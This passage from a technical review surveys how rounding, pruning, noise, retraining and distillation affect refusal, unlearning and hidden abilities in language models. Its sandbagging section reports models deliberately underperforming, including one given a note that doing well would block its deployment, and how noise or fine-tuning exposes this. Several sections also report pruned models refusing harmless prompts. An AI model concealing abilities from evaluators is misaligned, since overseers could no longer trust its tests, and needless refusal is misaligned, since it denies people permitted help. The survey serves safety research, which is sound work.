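| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

Qwen and Gemma needed different repairs, and each model's repair did little for the other. In Qwen, most of the damage came from rounding the first two layers, and protecting them took only 7% more cache memory. In Gemma, a few channels with large ranges had made the rounding steps too coarse for the other channels. To choose a repair, the researchers round one layer at a time to find the most sensitive one, then test whether finer steps in that layer restore refusal. This takes about 35 minutes of computing time per model.

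The first-order picture suggests that rounded weights could be repaired without using more bits. One could round them so that the error is the same size but has no net effect on refusal, or add a small correction that offsets the shift. But the sensitivities depend on the prompts. Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit copy shifted by +6.2 points in the forced start and −2.3 in the free start, so a correction fitted to the forced start could make the model refuse too much in the free start.

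Restoring the average would not stop the labels on individual prompts from changing either. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies had no significant net shift, but the judge's label changed on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama.

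## Refusal in pruned models

Rounding leaves every contribution in place but makes it slightly wrong. Pruning deletes contributions outright, so its effect on refusal depends on which side of an opposition loses more. If pruning deletes a share p of the push for refusing (P = 10) and a share n of the push against it (N = 8), then

margin = 10 × (1 − p) − 8 × (1 − n)

| Share of P deleted | Share of N deleted | Margin |
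|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.2 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.4 |

Random pruning is less likely to make the refusal margin negative when the opposing parts, P and N, are each spread over many small components. Suppose P adds 10 to the margin, N subtracts 8, and pruning deletes each component with a probability of 30%. If P and N are single components, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that pruning deletes P but not N, which leaves a margin of −8. If P instead consists of 100 components that each add 0.1, and N of 80 that each subtract 0.1, the margin after pruning averages 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.61, and it is negative only about 1% of the time.

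In practice, most pruning methods delete the parts of a model that seem to matter least, often judging this on ordinary text. The remaining components can also change their output in response to the deletion, as the suppressing heads in GPT-2 did.

### Deleting whole layers

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted layers from four small chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed the running state least. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B each lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28.

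The original models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused between 29% and 51%. But scores for math and calling software tools fell further, to at most 7% of their original values in every model. After correction for guessing, safety was on average the second least damaged of six abilities. If refusal were unusually brittle, safety should have been among the most damaged.

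The safety score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The difference between the refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts is therefore twice the score, minus one. By this calculation, the difference fell from 66 to about 25 percentage points in Llama, from 48 to 14 in SmolLM2, from 46 to 17 in Qwen and from 70 to 45 in OLMo. Pruning made the models worse at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. In Qwen, pruning must also have reduced the share of harmless prompts refused, from 51% to at most about a third.

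### Retraining the pruned models

Developers usually fine-tune a pruned model to recover what it lost. Dhoka and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned model on replies written by the original model, using different mixtures of six kinds of data, including safety. The table shows the results for Qwen. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
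|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, then retrained on equal shares of all six kinds | about 99% | 59% |
| Pruned, then retrained mostly on the most damaged abilities | about 68% | 9% |
| Pruned, then retrained without safety data | 50% | 6% |

Retraining on equal shares made the model refuse too much again, as the original had. Retraining without safety data fixed this, but the model then refused only half of the unsafe prompts. The combined safety score barely reflects the difference, at 0.73 for the original and 0.72 for the version retrained without safety data. SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off, refusing 43% of unsafe and 8% of harmless prompts after training on one mixture, compared with 75% and 21% after training on equal shares.

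One would expect this if retraining mostly raises or lowers the margin on all prompts together. But the trade-off is not strict, since the model in the third row of the table separates unsafe from harmless prompts better than the original Qwen did.

Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 replies. They did not judge whether the replies not counted as refusals were harmful. Some of the lost refusals may therefore have become warnings or confused text, as happened when researchers removed refusal neurons from Qwen3-4B.

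### When refusals turn into nonsense

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, separated confused replies from harmful ones. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a chat model that accepts images and text, on 420 harmful inputs. They pruned it with Wanda, which deletes individual weights that are small or receive weak inputs. The share of weights deleted is called sparsity.

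| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% sparsity | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% sparsity | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% sparsity | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% sparsity | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit rounding | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Between 30% and 50% sparsity, genuine refusals fell by about 10 points, but harmful compliance fell too. Incoherent replies rose sharply, from under 4% to 22%. A search for missing refusal phrases would have counted all of these incoherent replies as lost safety. Among coherent replies, the share of refusals fell more steadily, from 39% in the original model to 33% at 30% sparsity and 28% at 50%.

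Even before pruning, the model complied with most of the harmful inputs. A model that refuses nearly all of them might respond differently to pruning.

### Is refusal concentrated or spread out?

Elluru and colleagues then tested whether the refusals depended on particular components. They copied internal activations from harmless inputs into runs on harmful ones and ranked 81 components by how much this changed the model's preference for refusing. They pruned the 30 highest-ranked components to 50% sparsity and, for comparison, did the same to ten random selections of 30. By this test, the highest-ranked components were no more important to refusal than randomly chosen ones. The model gave genuine refusals 32.5% of the time after the targeted pruning and 32.6% after the random pruning, and it complied with harmful requests 65.4% and 65.2% of the time, respectively.

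Earlier work had suggested the opposite. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) lists six studies that looked for safety in particular sets of weights. The earliest, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested two Llama-2 chat models. Deleting less than 3% of the weights, chosen because they mattered for safe replies but not for ordinary tasks, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. The smaller model's average accuracy on ordinary tests, originally 0.58, stayed above 0.5.

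The two results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments deleted very different things. Wei and colleagues deleted the individual weights that mattered most for safety. Elluru and colleagues deleted half of the weights inside large components. If they used the usual Wanda rule, it would have kept the half that contributed most to each component's output. A component can contain a few decisive weights and still pass that test.

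The random comparison also overlapped with the targeted one. A random choice of 30 components out of 81 includes about 11 from the critical set on average, so each random test probably damaged about a third of the components it was meant to spare.

The measurements also differ. Wei and colleagues counted a request as successful when the reply lacked standard refusal wording, so their 90% success rate may include replies that neither refused nor helped. Such replies probably don't explain the whole effect, because the pruned models still did reasonably well on ordinary tasks.

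Later evidence suggests that refusal is somewhat concentrated in a few layers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted refusal-related weights from three Llama and Qwen models. Deleting them from only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, had the same effect as deleting them throughout. Zong and colleagues' weight-copying experiments also pointed to a short block of layers.

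Refusal also depends on which components a pruning method spares. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* compares ordinary pruning with a version that protects components important for safety. With 30% of Llama-2-7B-chat pruned, the model wrongly accepted 35% of prompts after ordinary pruning and 22% after the protective version. If refusal were spread evenly through the model, protecting selected components should not have helped this much.

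So deleting exactly the small set of weights that refusal depends on can disable it, while ordinary pruning usually damages only part of that set, along with many other weights. Ordinary pruning may still damage the set more than random pruning would, because a method that scores weights by their importance on everyday text could give low scores to weights that matter for refusing but not for everyday tasks. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

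Refusal doesn't depend on the decisive weights alone, because changes elsewhere in the model can undo it. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant weights, up to 67% of the total, and then fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on 50 ordinary examples. Harmful requests still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 91% when nothing was frozen.

Training can also change how concentrated refusal is. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off the neurons that mattered most for safety while training four models to refuse without them. Coalson and Hong's training was similar but used directions instead of neurons. Afterward, the models rarely gave harmful answers even when three times as many neurons were deleted as in an untreated model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies the same idea to attention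 heads by dropping some of them during training. The concentration therefore seems to result from how models are currently trained for safety.

### Pruning that strengthens refusal

If deleting part of P weakens refusal, deleting part of N should strengthen it. Wei and colleagues saw a hint of this when deleting the weights least important for safe replies made their smaller Llama model slightly harder to manipulate.

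Si, Li and colleagues (2026) made this the goal in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. They deleted about 3% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's parameters, choosing those more involved in its unsafe replies than in its safe ones. The model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The table shows results for four of their models. The middle column counts refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the quality scores are out of 10.

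| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Answer quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8%, 1.2% | 22.7%, 46.0% | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8%, 3.8% | 16.3%, 24.3% | 8.90, 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7%, 1.0% | 42.5%, 65.0% | 7.35, 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2%, 3.7% | 43.0%, 24.3% | 8.61, 7.13 |

Three of these models also refused more harmless prompts. This fits the arithmetic, because a smaller N raises the margin on every prompt where N was active. The Llama variant is an exception. Further fine-tuning had damaged its safety training before the experiment, so pruning may have changed more than the balance between refusing and complying.

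Si and colleagues found that pruning Mistral made unsafe openings less likely and refusal phrases more likely in its predictions. The pruned model predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as before, so pruning seems to have changed how it replies rather than how well it processes the request.

Jailbreaks also worked less often. Four kinds of attack had succeeded 46% to 54% of the time, and afterward they succeeded 1% to 22% of the time. But a stronger tendency to refuse could produce all of these results without making the model less able to write a harmful answer.

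### What remains when refusal is gone

Orgad and colleagues tested that ability directly by deleting weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. The deleted weights made up at most about 0.001% of each model. They then disabled refusal and started each reply with compliant words. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to someone trying to cause harm.

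The next table shows how far the average score fell while accuracy on trivia questions dropped by no more than 0.05 or 0.10.

| Model | Score with refusal disabled | Reduction, accuracy loss up to 0.05 | Reduction, accuracy loss up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo-3-7B, trained on example replies | 0.60 | 39% | 39% |
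| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO as well | 0.64 | 83% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 12% | 40% |

When refusal was disabled, pruned models often produced repetitive or meaningless text instead of a harmful answer. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Deleting weights selected using one kind of harmful request, such as requests for malware, also reduced harmful answers to other kinds.

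The researchers measured these reductions on the same requests they used to tune the method. The effect was smaller on a separate set, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen still scored 0.46.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, an abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference that appears to be an earlier version of this work, calls the weights a "compact" set. The weights are few but not all in one place. The search that traced refusal to a few layers found no comparably short range of layers for harmful answers. The smallest successful range covered half the model in Llama, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models.

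Mistral is the important exception, because Si and colleagues' main result came from a slightly earlier version of the same model. With refusal intact, Orgad and colleagues' pruning cut Mistral's harmfulness score by 66% at the smaller accuracy loss, and the share of replies with refusals or warnings rose from 40% to 83%. When they disabled refusal, most of the benefit disappeared. Pruning may therefore have mainly removed something that held refusal back in Mistral, leaving the model still able to answer harmful requests. Si and colleagues deleted thousands of times as many weights, so they may have damaged that ability too, but they never tested the model with refusal disabled.

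The two OLMo rows suggest that the separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities grows during safety training. Orgad and colleagues cannot tell whether DPO itself causes this, because the later version had also been trained for longer.

### Weakening the opponent or strengthening refusal

Suppose a developer wants to raise the margin from 2 to 6. Halving N does this, and so does adding 4 to P.

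| Change | P | N | Margin | Standard deviation with independent 10% errors | Loss of P that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.28 | 20% |
| Halve N | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1.08 | 60% |
| Add 4 to P | 14 | 8 | 6 | 1.61 | 43% |

Halving N is more robust than adding to P because it reduces the total size of the contributions that can go wrong and leaves a smaller opposing contribution if P fails. With P gone entirely, the margin is −4 after halving N but −8 after adding to P.

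The experiments partly support this. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions, which often weakens refusal. Llama's harmfulness score was then 0.30 without the earlier pruning and 0.04 with it. The benefit was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 0.22 without pruning and 0.15 with it. Si and colleagues compared pruning with added safety training, using DPO. In Mistral-7B, DPO lowered unsafe replies only from 22.8% to 17.0%, but without the large rise in needless refusals. This is a weak test of strengthening P, because a developer could do much more than a single light round of DPO.

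The sturdier result has a drawback, because the push against refusing also helps models answer harmless questions normally. After Orgad and colleagues' pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models mostly still answered but often apologized first. Llama also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, so its judgment of harm was partly impaired.

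The removal is not permanent either, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the ability to give harmful answers. A judge model rated the recovered answers as less useful than those of unpruned models. One jailbreak, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, also still partly worked against the pruned Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original 0.22.

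Later rounding should be less likely to undo a deletion than to undo a small fine-tuning change, because a deleted weight is exactly zero and a format such as NF4 can store zero without error. Errors in the remaining weights could still shift the margin. Si and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they pruned a Mistral model that was already rounded to 8 bits. Its unsafe replies fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. None of these studies pruned a model first and then rounded it to 4 bits.

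## Unlearned and hidden abilities under rounding, noise, retraining and distillation

Orgad and colleagues' pruned models stopped giving most harmful answers, but fine-tuning on 30 examples brought much of the ability back. Unlearning usually relies on training instead of deletion, but it too can suppress an ability without removing it.

Suppose a model's knowledge of a banned fact pushes it toward stating the fact with a strength of 10. Training can leave that knowledge in place and add an opposing push of 12, or it can remove the knowledge and add an opposing push of only 2. The net push is −2 in both cases, so the two models behave alike in a test. If a later change removes a quarter of the opposing push, the first model states the fact again (10 − 9 = 1), but the second still doesn't (0 − 1.5 = −1.5).

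Training could instead suppress the fact by blocking the route the model uses to look it up. Either way, the practical test is to disturb the model and see whether the ability comes back.

### How unlearning works

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Developers could achieve this by retraining from scratch without that data, but this is usually too expensive.

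The simplest shortcut is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the actual next word of a text less probable, the opposite of ordinary training. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to the same purpose by treating the forget set as rejected replies. Either method can wreck a model when used alone, so researchers continue ordinary training on the retain set at the same time, or penalize the model when its predictions on that set drift from the original model's.

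### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six such methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Before rounding, the models treated with the four constrained methods retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and this rose to 83% after rounding.

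The table shows their results for the news articles. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones.

| Model | Forgotten articles, before rounding | Forgotten articles, 4 bits | Other articles, before rounding | Other articles, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
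| Gradient ascent, plus retain training | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, plus drift penalty | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, plus retain training | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO, plus drift penalty | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two columns are the most informative. Rounding normally reduces a model's ability, as it did in the original and the retrained model. But in the four constrained models, it improved answers about the articles they were meant to remember. Unlearning had damaged that knowledge too, and rounding undid the damage. All four ended within 3 points of the rounded original. Scores also moved toward the rounded original with Harry Potter, where one unlearned model started above it and fell.

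Gradient ascent alone looks perfectly robust only because it destroyed the model. The retrained model never learned the articles, so it had nothing to recover and its score barely moved.

Rounding to 4 bits also brought back word-for-word copying. After gradient ascent with a drift penalty, the Harry Potter model scored 13.0 on continuing passages from the novels before rounding and 75.6 after it, compared with 85.3 for the rounded original. GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge of the news articles as plain rounding did. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

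*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later summarized the news results and gave a smaller rise, from 13% to 54%. These figures match the copying scores of the four constrained methods divided by the score of the unrounded original. But rounding also lowers the original's own copying score, from 58.4 to 34.2. Measured against the rounded original, the 54% becomes about 92%, which means that nearly all the copying that could return did return.

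### Why the update disappears

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding that erases small weight changes. With a step of 0.1, an update from 0.32 to 0.34 disappears because both values round to 0.3. At 8 bits, the step is sixteen times finer, at 0.00625, so the two weights round to about 0.319 and 0.338 and most of the update survives.

Unlearning methods are designed to make small changes, because large ones damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Llama-3-8B's developers trained it at a peak rate of 0.0003.

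Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model changed after gradient ascent with retain training on the news articles. The weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% did not change. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model.

That percentage probably overstates the overlap in a working model, because their rounding step depends on the largest and smallest weights in the whole model or in a large block of it. Practical 4-bit formats set much finer steps for small groups of weights. Even at their step, rounding doesn't erase every change. A weight that moves by 0.00003 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of crossing a rounding boundary, so in a model of this size several hundred thousand weights would jump a full step.

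None of this involves cancellation, because the update would vanish in the same way if every component pushed in the same direction. Independent errors on two opposing sides should make some rounded copies forget more and others less. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests of four constrained methods, on two measures and two sets of text, rounding moved all 16 forgetting scores back up.

### Erasure or a narrow region

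Wang and colleagues argue instead that unlearning finds a solution that works only very close to the trained weights, so any small change to them brings the knowledge back. As evidence, they moved an unlearned model's weights along two random directions and found that the loss on the forget set rose much more steeply than the loss on the retain set.

Both explanations may be partly right, but they make different predictions about errors other than rounding. The reversed error that Kaya used to study refusal could distinguish them. In the example above, rounding moves the unlearned weight from 0.34 to 0.3, an error of −0.04. Half of that is the −0.02 error that rounding would have caused in the original weight, and the other half undoes the update. Reversing the error gives 0.38, and the half that undid the update now doubles it. If rounding mainly erases the update, the reversed error should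 therefore make the model forget more. If forgetting holds only in a narrow region, the reversed error should bring the knowledge back, as rounding does.

Without that test, the recovery of ordinary knowledge favors erasure. Moving a model out of a narrow region where forgetting succeeds could bring back the banned articles, but it would not obviously bring every model's other scores so close to those of the rounded original.

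### Methods that resist rounding

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger updates but confines them to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Wang and colleagues instead round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the forgetting has to work under rounding from the start, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. This method's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because training against rounding would help under either one.

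The table gives scores on the news articles, all at 4 bits.

| Unlearning method | Protection | Forgotten articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | not needed | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, plus drift penalty | none | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Gradient ascent, plus drift penalty | SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Gradient ascent, plus drift penalty | Wang and colleagues | 33.0 | 38.9 |
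| NPO, plus retain training | none | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO, plus retain training | SURE | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO, plus retain training | Wang and colleagues | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both remedies bring forgetting to about the level of the retrained model. Both fall well short of that model on the articles that should be remembered, although the newer method loses less. SURE can also do wider damage, and in one Harry Potter model it lowered a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 before any rounding.

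Another approach freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, known as a low-rank adapter. Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, report that concentrating the update in the adapter helps it survive rounding. For NPO with retain training on the Harry Potter data, using an adapter raised the 4-bit model's score on knowledge it should keep from 50.2 to 58.1. Adapters also made it harder to tell from some 4-bit models' behavior that they had been trained on the text they were meant to forget.

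Two other unlearning methods from 2026 hold up fairly well under rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses a method called MASC. Rounding a model after MASC raised its score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a rounded retrained model. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the groups of neurons that seem to store the unwanted knowledge. After rounding to 4 bits, that knowledge stayed largely forgotten, but other abilities declined somewhat.

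Mishra and Mehreen had less success. Their method requires the unlearned model's output scores on forgotten examples to differ from the original's by a minimum amount, which is meant to force larger weight changes. In their results, the unprotected model scored 49.5 on the forgotten articles at 4 bits, and the best version of their method scored 47.4. A large change in output doesn't require a large change in any one weight. DPO made GPT-2 much less toxic through tiny changes spread across the network, and unlearning can also work this way.

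The trade-off may be hard to escape. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B with adapters and 4-bit rounding. None combined strong forgetting, good general ability and resistance to rounding. Once they made forgetting robust, accuracy collapsed on the knowledge the model was meant to keep. This result is less encouraging than that of Barros and colleagues, though the models, data and rounding setups differ.

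### Random noise and deliberate underperformance

Hidden abilities matter in safety testing because developers decide which safeguards a model needs by testing what dangerous things it can do. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that shallow unlearning could produce such a model by accident, because the dangerous ability would still be there after the test.

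Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to expose hidden abilities by adding random numbers to a model's weights. They drew the numbers from a bell curve and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps, by which point most models were close to incoherent. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and calculated

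improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The models underperformed for one of three reasons. Some were prompted to answer wrongly. Others were "password-locked", which means they had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was given a note that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at math.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when trying | Ratio when underperforming |
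|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, grade-school math | prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 7B, grade-school math | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, grade-school math | note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Across all tests, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models when they were not underperforming. In two noisy versions of Mistral Large, accuracy rose from about 67% to 100%, though on only 30 problems. Those versions no longer mentioned the note in their written reasoning.

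The ratio exaggerates some of these gains. A model that deliberately answers four-option questions wrongly can score well below the 25% it would get by guessing. If noise merely made its answers random, a score of 10% would rise to 25%, a ratio of 2.5, without revealing any ability. The math results are more convincing because those questions have no options to guess from.

The contrast also depends on starting accuracy. A model that answers mostly wrongly has more wrong answers for noise to correct, just as accurate reward models had more right decisions to lose. A model already doing its best has little room to improve, so part of the contrast would appear even if the mechanism for underperforming were no more fragile than the rest of the network. But starting accuracy can't easily explain a fivefold improvement in math, because a random change to a wrong answer rarely produces the right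 number. In those cases, noise must have disrupted the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact.

### Later tests of noise

The effect has held up only in part. Taylor and colleagues reproduced it in models prompted to underperform, then tried noise on models trained to underperform. The trained models came from an exercise in which one team built five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two once it could train them.

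The researchers tried noise only after the exercise ended. They found it promising but saw no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome. The first team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, which made them harder to detect than a model that follows an instruction to fail.

Fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

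Random noise also does not always remove trained restraints. Kaya's random errors, which were as large as those from 4-bit rounding, barely changed two chat models' average compliance with harmful requests. Average refusal in those models therefore seems stable within a region around the original weights at least as wide as a rounding error, although behavior at any one point in that region can differ.

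The two studies summarize the effects of noise differently, which explains some of the apparent conflict. Tice and colleagues kept the best score from about 500 noisy versions of a model, whereas Kaya's result is an average over six. A search through hundreds of copies would probably find larger shifts than those six showed, even if the average stayed the same. A safety evaluator can reasonably look for the best of many noisy copies, but its score is a poor estimate of what an ordinary disturbance will do.

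### Relearning

Rounding and noise disturb a model without teaching it anything. A stricter test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on a small amount of the forgotten material and measure how quickly the ability returns. If the model relearns much faster than one that never had the ability, some of the old knowledge was probably still in the weights.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 measures of forgetting in models that accept images and text, and warns that a low score may reflect suppressed output or general damage instead of removed knowledge. All 13 measures were less reliable when the researchers retrained the models than when they quantized them. In a separate comparison of ten unlearning methods, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score, 0.881 out of 1, but the lowest score for remaining abilities, 0.066. As in the news experiment, a model with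 few remaining abilities has little to relearn from.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether perfect behavior would be enough for unlearning. They trained small language models with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a "filtered" model of the same design on English alone. The filtered model had never learned Korean, so no unlearning method could be expected to do better.

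They then trained two students to imitate the filtered model on both languages:

- One student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean.
- The other started from random weights.

Both students learned by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's word probabilities are from the teacher's:

divergence = sum of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for each possible next word and q is the student's. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match, and 0.51 if the teacher gives two words 50% each and the student gives them 90% and 10%. For both students the divergence fell nearly to zero, so each behaved almost exactly like a model never trained on Korean.

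The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning at each point. The student with the old weights relearned Korean quickly, but the student that began with random weights learned it at about the same pace as the filtered model. The result was the same in a second experiment where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

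Since both students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from their starting weights. Training on outputs taught the first student to behave as if it didn't know Korean, but left much of its knowledge in place. So even an ideal unlearning target doesn't guarantee that knowledge is removed if training starts from the old model.

### Distilling an unlearned model

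A filtered model is rarely available, since having one would make unlearning unnecessary. Lee and colleagues therefore tested ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used three methods:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all words when it sees forget-set text.
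- Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations on such text in a random direction.

Each unlearned model relearned the lost ability quickly. Randomly initialized students distilled from these models relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model.

The student can train on the unwanted material during distillation without learning it. Its training data is the original mixture of text, including the Korean half, but its targets are the teacher's predictions instead of the actual next words. On Korean text, those predictions contain little useful information. To make the teacher, the researchers needed to label less than 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

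Distillation still needs a teacher that has lost the unwanted ability and kept the others. In the arithmetic experiment, the maximum-entropy teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and had 1.3% on multiplication and division. The representation-misdirection teacher had 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

### Noise followed by distillation

Training a student from random weights is costly, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It has three steps:

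1. Unlearn the ability with an ordinary method to produce a teacher.
2. Damage a copy of the teacher by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher until it reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

The second step uses the formula

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

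The number α controls how much of each old weight is removed, and β scales the noise that replaces it. The copy is identical to the old model when α = 0 and is an entirely new random network when α = 1 and β = 1. If a weight is 0.50, the random draw is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212.

The researchers scored robustness by how much of the gap between plain unlearning and data filtering the method closed:

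robustness = (UNDO − unlearning only) / (filtering − unlearning only)

Each term is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. Suppose relearning brings accuracy to 80% after plain unlearning, 20% after filtering and 35% after UNDO. The robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75.

More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before the improvement was meaningful. The amount of noise mattered much less than the shrinking, and shrinking alone could work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing power.

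Noise exposed hidden abilities in the sandbagging tests, but it helps remove them in UNDO. Tice and colleagues added small amounts of noise, which disrupted the underperformance before destroying the ability. UNDO damages both the ability and the suppression that hides it, then rebuilds only the behavior that the teacher shows, so nothing in the training restores the hidden ability.

The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise to Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model consistently resisted seven kinds of relearning better than unlearning alone did. But its score on a broad knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other robust methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers suspect undertraining,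 because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

### What a new student does and doesn't inherit

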